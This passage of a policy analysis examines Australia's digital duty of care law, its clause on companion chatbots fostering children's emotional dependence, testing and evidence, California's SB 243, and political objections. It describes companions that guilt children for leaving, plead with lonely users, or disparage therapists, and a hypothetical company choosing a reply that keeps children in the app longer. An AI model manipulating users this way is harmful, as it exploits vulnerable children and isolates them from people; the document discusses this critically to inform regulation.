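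A company could comply by instructing the model to let users leave and to speak well of their friends, and by turning off messages that urge a child to return. It would also need to know which users are children, or else apply these limits to everyone. The clause doesn't protect adults, so a companion may still plead with a lonely 40-year-old not to leave. Under the new duty, a company that wants to keep its teenage users will have to change how its characters behave, in addition to filtering out explicit material.

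#### The therapeutic chatbot

A chatbot for anxious teenagers needs some warmth, because few of them would confide in an impersonal one. It may ask every evening how they slept, remember what frightens them and say it is glad they came back. A strict reader of the clause could find intimacy and dependence in all of this.

The fourth element should protect a well-designed product. If the chatbot helps a boy work out how to tell his mother, or gives him a counsellor's number and asks the next day whether he called, it is leading him towards people. If it tells him that a therapist would only judge him, the clause covers it, and a medical-sounding name shouldn't exempt it.

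The difficult case is a girl who has been on a waiting list for eight months and talks to the chatbot because she has nobody else. She depends on it in place of a human relationship, but the health system caused that, not the chatbot. A cautious company might respond to the clause by making its chatbot colder or ending the conversation as soon as she becomes emotional. That would be a loss, since in the Adelaide University survey more victims of online sexual abuse had told an AI than had told a professional. The bill excludes some public health and harm reduction material from the duty, but it isn't clear whether a supportive chat would qualify.

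### What would count as proof

Testing for emotional dependence takes longer than testing for restricted material. A tester can ask for a sexual story and get an answer within a minute. To find out whether a character competes with a child's friends, the tester has to mention some friends, come back over several days, and see what the character does when she tries to leave. She could script 50 such farewells and count the replies that make her feel guilty. The count would be a fair measure of how much the character encourages dependence, although it couldn't show that any real child became dependent.

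The company's own records could be better evidence. Suppose a company tests two replies to children who say good night. One wishes the child sweet dreams, and the other asks why she is leaving so soon. The second keeps children in the app for an average of 12 more minutes, so the company adopts it. A record of that decision would prove more than screenshots, because it would show that the company knew the reply kept children in the app longer and chose it for that reason. The annual risk assessments may reveal some of these experiments, if companies describe them honestly.

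### California and the penalties elsewhere

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and sets more specific duties. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Compliance with this rule is easier to check than compliance with a rule about "emotional intimacy". But a companion could give its reminders on time and still plead with the child between them. Californians can also sue for at least US$1,000 per violation. Stan reports that Wells said Australia's maximum penalty of 5% sits between Canada's 3% and the European Union's 6%. Britain's maximum is 10%.

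### What applies until late 2027

The duty takes effect in a year, according to Stan, so around late November 2027. Until then, companions remain under the industry codes and the DIS Standard, and eSafety can keep sending notices under the Basic Online Safety Expectations. In the meantime, a character that makes a child feel guilty for logging off won't break any Australian online safety rule unless it also produces restricted or unlawful material.

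Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's summary of the September draft, says the new regime would replace the codes, the standards and the Expectations. Reports on the final law confirm that it supersedes the industry codes, but they don't give a separate end date for the codes or settle what happens to the Expectations. It would be simplest for the old rules to end on the day the duty begins.

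If that happens, parts of the codes will never operate. eSafety can't demand compliance reports from providers of stand-alone companions until March 2027, so it would get at most one from each. The industry's review of the codes, due in March 2028, would come too late to serve a purpose.

Some useful detail could disappear too, such as the DIS Standard's express requirement to test models. A general duty to do what is reasonably practicable should still require testing, because it is an obvious precaution. But an express requirement is easier to enforce than one inferred from a general duty. Companies would also lose the definitions they have spent a year learning.

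The change could also help companies that have ignored the codes. In Australian law, repealing a rule doesn't normally cancel liabilities already incurred under it, so a company that breached the DIS Standard could still face a penalty. But a company that breaches a code isn't liable for a penalty until it disobeys a direction. If eSafety hasn't issued a direction by the time the codes end, there may be nothing to penalise.

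eSafety could make good use of the interval. Under the Expectations, it can already ask companion companies what they do to prevent emotional dependence, and it could repeat its survey questions on control. It would then have figures from before the clause took effect, which it lacked for companion use when the under-16 rule began.

### The objections

The opposition's communications spokeswoman, Sarah Henderson, called the legislation vague and said it relied on "undefined concepts of harm", Information Age reports. This is unfair to the law as a whole, because its lists of harms are long and most of the entries, such as child sexual abuse material, are well understood. The objection is much stronger against the catch-all and the chatbot clause, where a company has to guess what a court will consider intimate. Guidance from eSafety with worked examples would help, and a year is long enough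 to write it.

The large penalties make the vagueness matter more. The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that vaguely defined harms and fines of up to 5% of revenue would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A company may be fined for leaving up a harmful post but usually loses nothing by removing a lawful one, so when in doubt it will remove too much. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, went further and called the bill a "blank check for political censorship". Some critics used the word "Orwellian", according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*.

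One reply is that the bill did not require platforms to suppress certain "excluded" material, including journalism, academic research, entertainment and material connected with court proceedings. Another is that the duty is narrower than Taylor suggests. UTS (2026) argued that the September draft was unlikely to extend in practice even to risks to elections or media freedom, which the European Union's Digital Services Act does cover. Wells also rejected the claim that the provision on hostility to women would catch opinions about feminism. Platforms still have an incentive to be overcautious, but for these reasons they are unlikely to suppress political opinion.

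The speech argument is weaker for chatbots, since limiting a character's affection for a 12-year-old doesn't silence anybody's opinion. The greater risk, as the therapeutic chatbot illustrates, is that a company will avoid trouble by making its product useless to children in distress. The exclusion for entertainment creates the opposite risk, that the clause will restrict too little. It is meant for things like film and television, but a companion company may well argue that all role-play is entertainment. There is good reason to expect a court to reject that argument, because it would exempt most of what the chatbot clause covers.

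The exposure draft would have let the Minister add to the lists of harms by regulation, and the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* (2026) objected that this gave her too much power. The Point reports that the government removed the power after a public backlash. Only Parliament can now extend the lists, so a new harm may have to wait for an amendment unless it fits the catch-all for children. Chaney's clause suggests that the wait can be short when a prime minister takes an interest, but it would probably be longer for a harm that had not been in the news.

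Brat also objected that the law would put "disproportionate compliance burdens on American companies relative to competitors". The duty applies to any service that Australians use, whatever the provider's nationality, and TikTok's owner is Chinese. American companies will bear much of the cost because they run most of the large platforms. A better argument would be that any company with staff and assets in Australia has to comply, while a small one overseas can ignore the law and probably won't pay any penalty. That puts law-abiding companion companies at a real disadvantage, but the codes have the same problem.

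Taylor has promised to repeal the law if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News. That election is due by May, about six months after the duty takes effect, so eSafety is unlikely to have finished a court case by then. Companies may put off expensive changes until they know the result. A Coalition government would need the Senate's agreement to repeal the law. By then the industry codes will probably be gone, and repealing the Act that replaced them wouldn't bring them back. Unless the new government restored the codes or wrote new rules, Australia would have fewer rules for companion chatbots than it has now.
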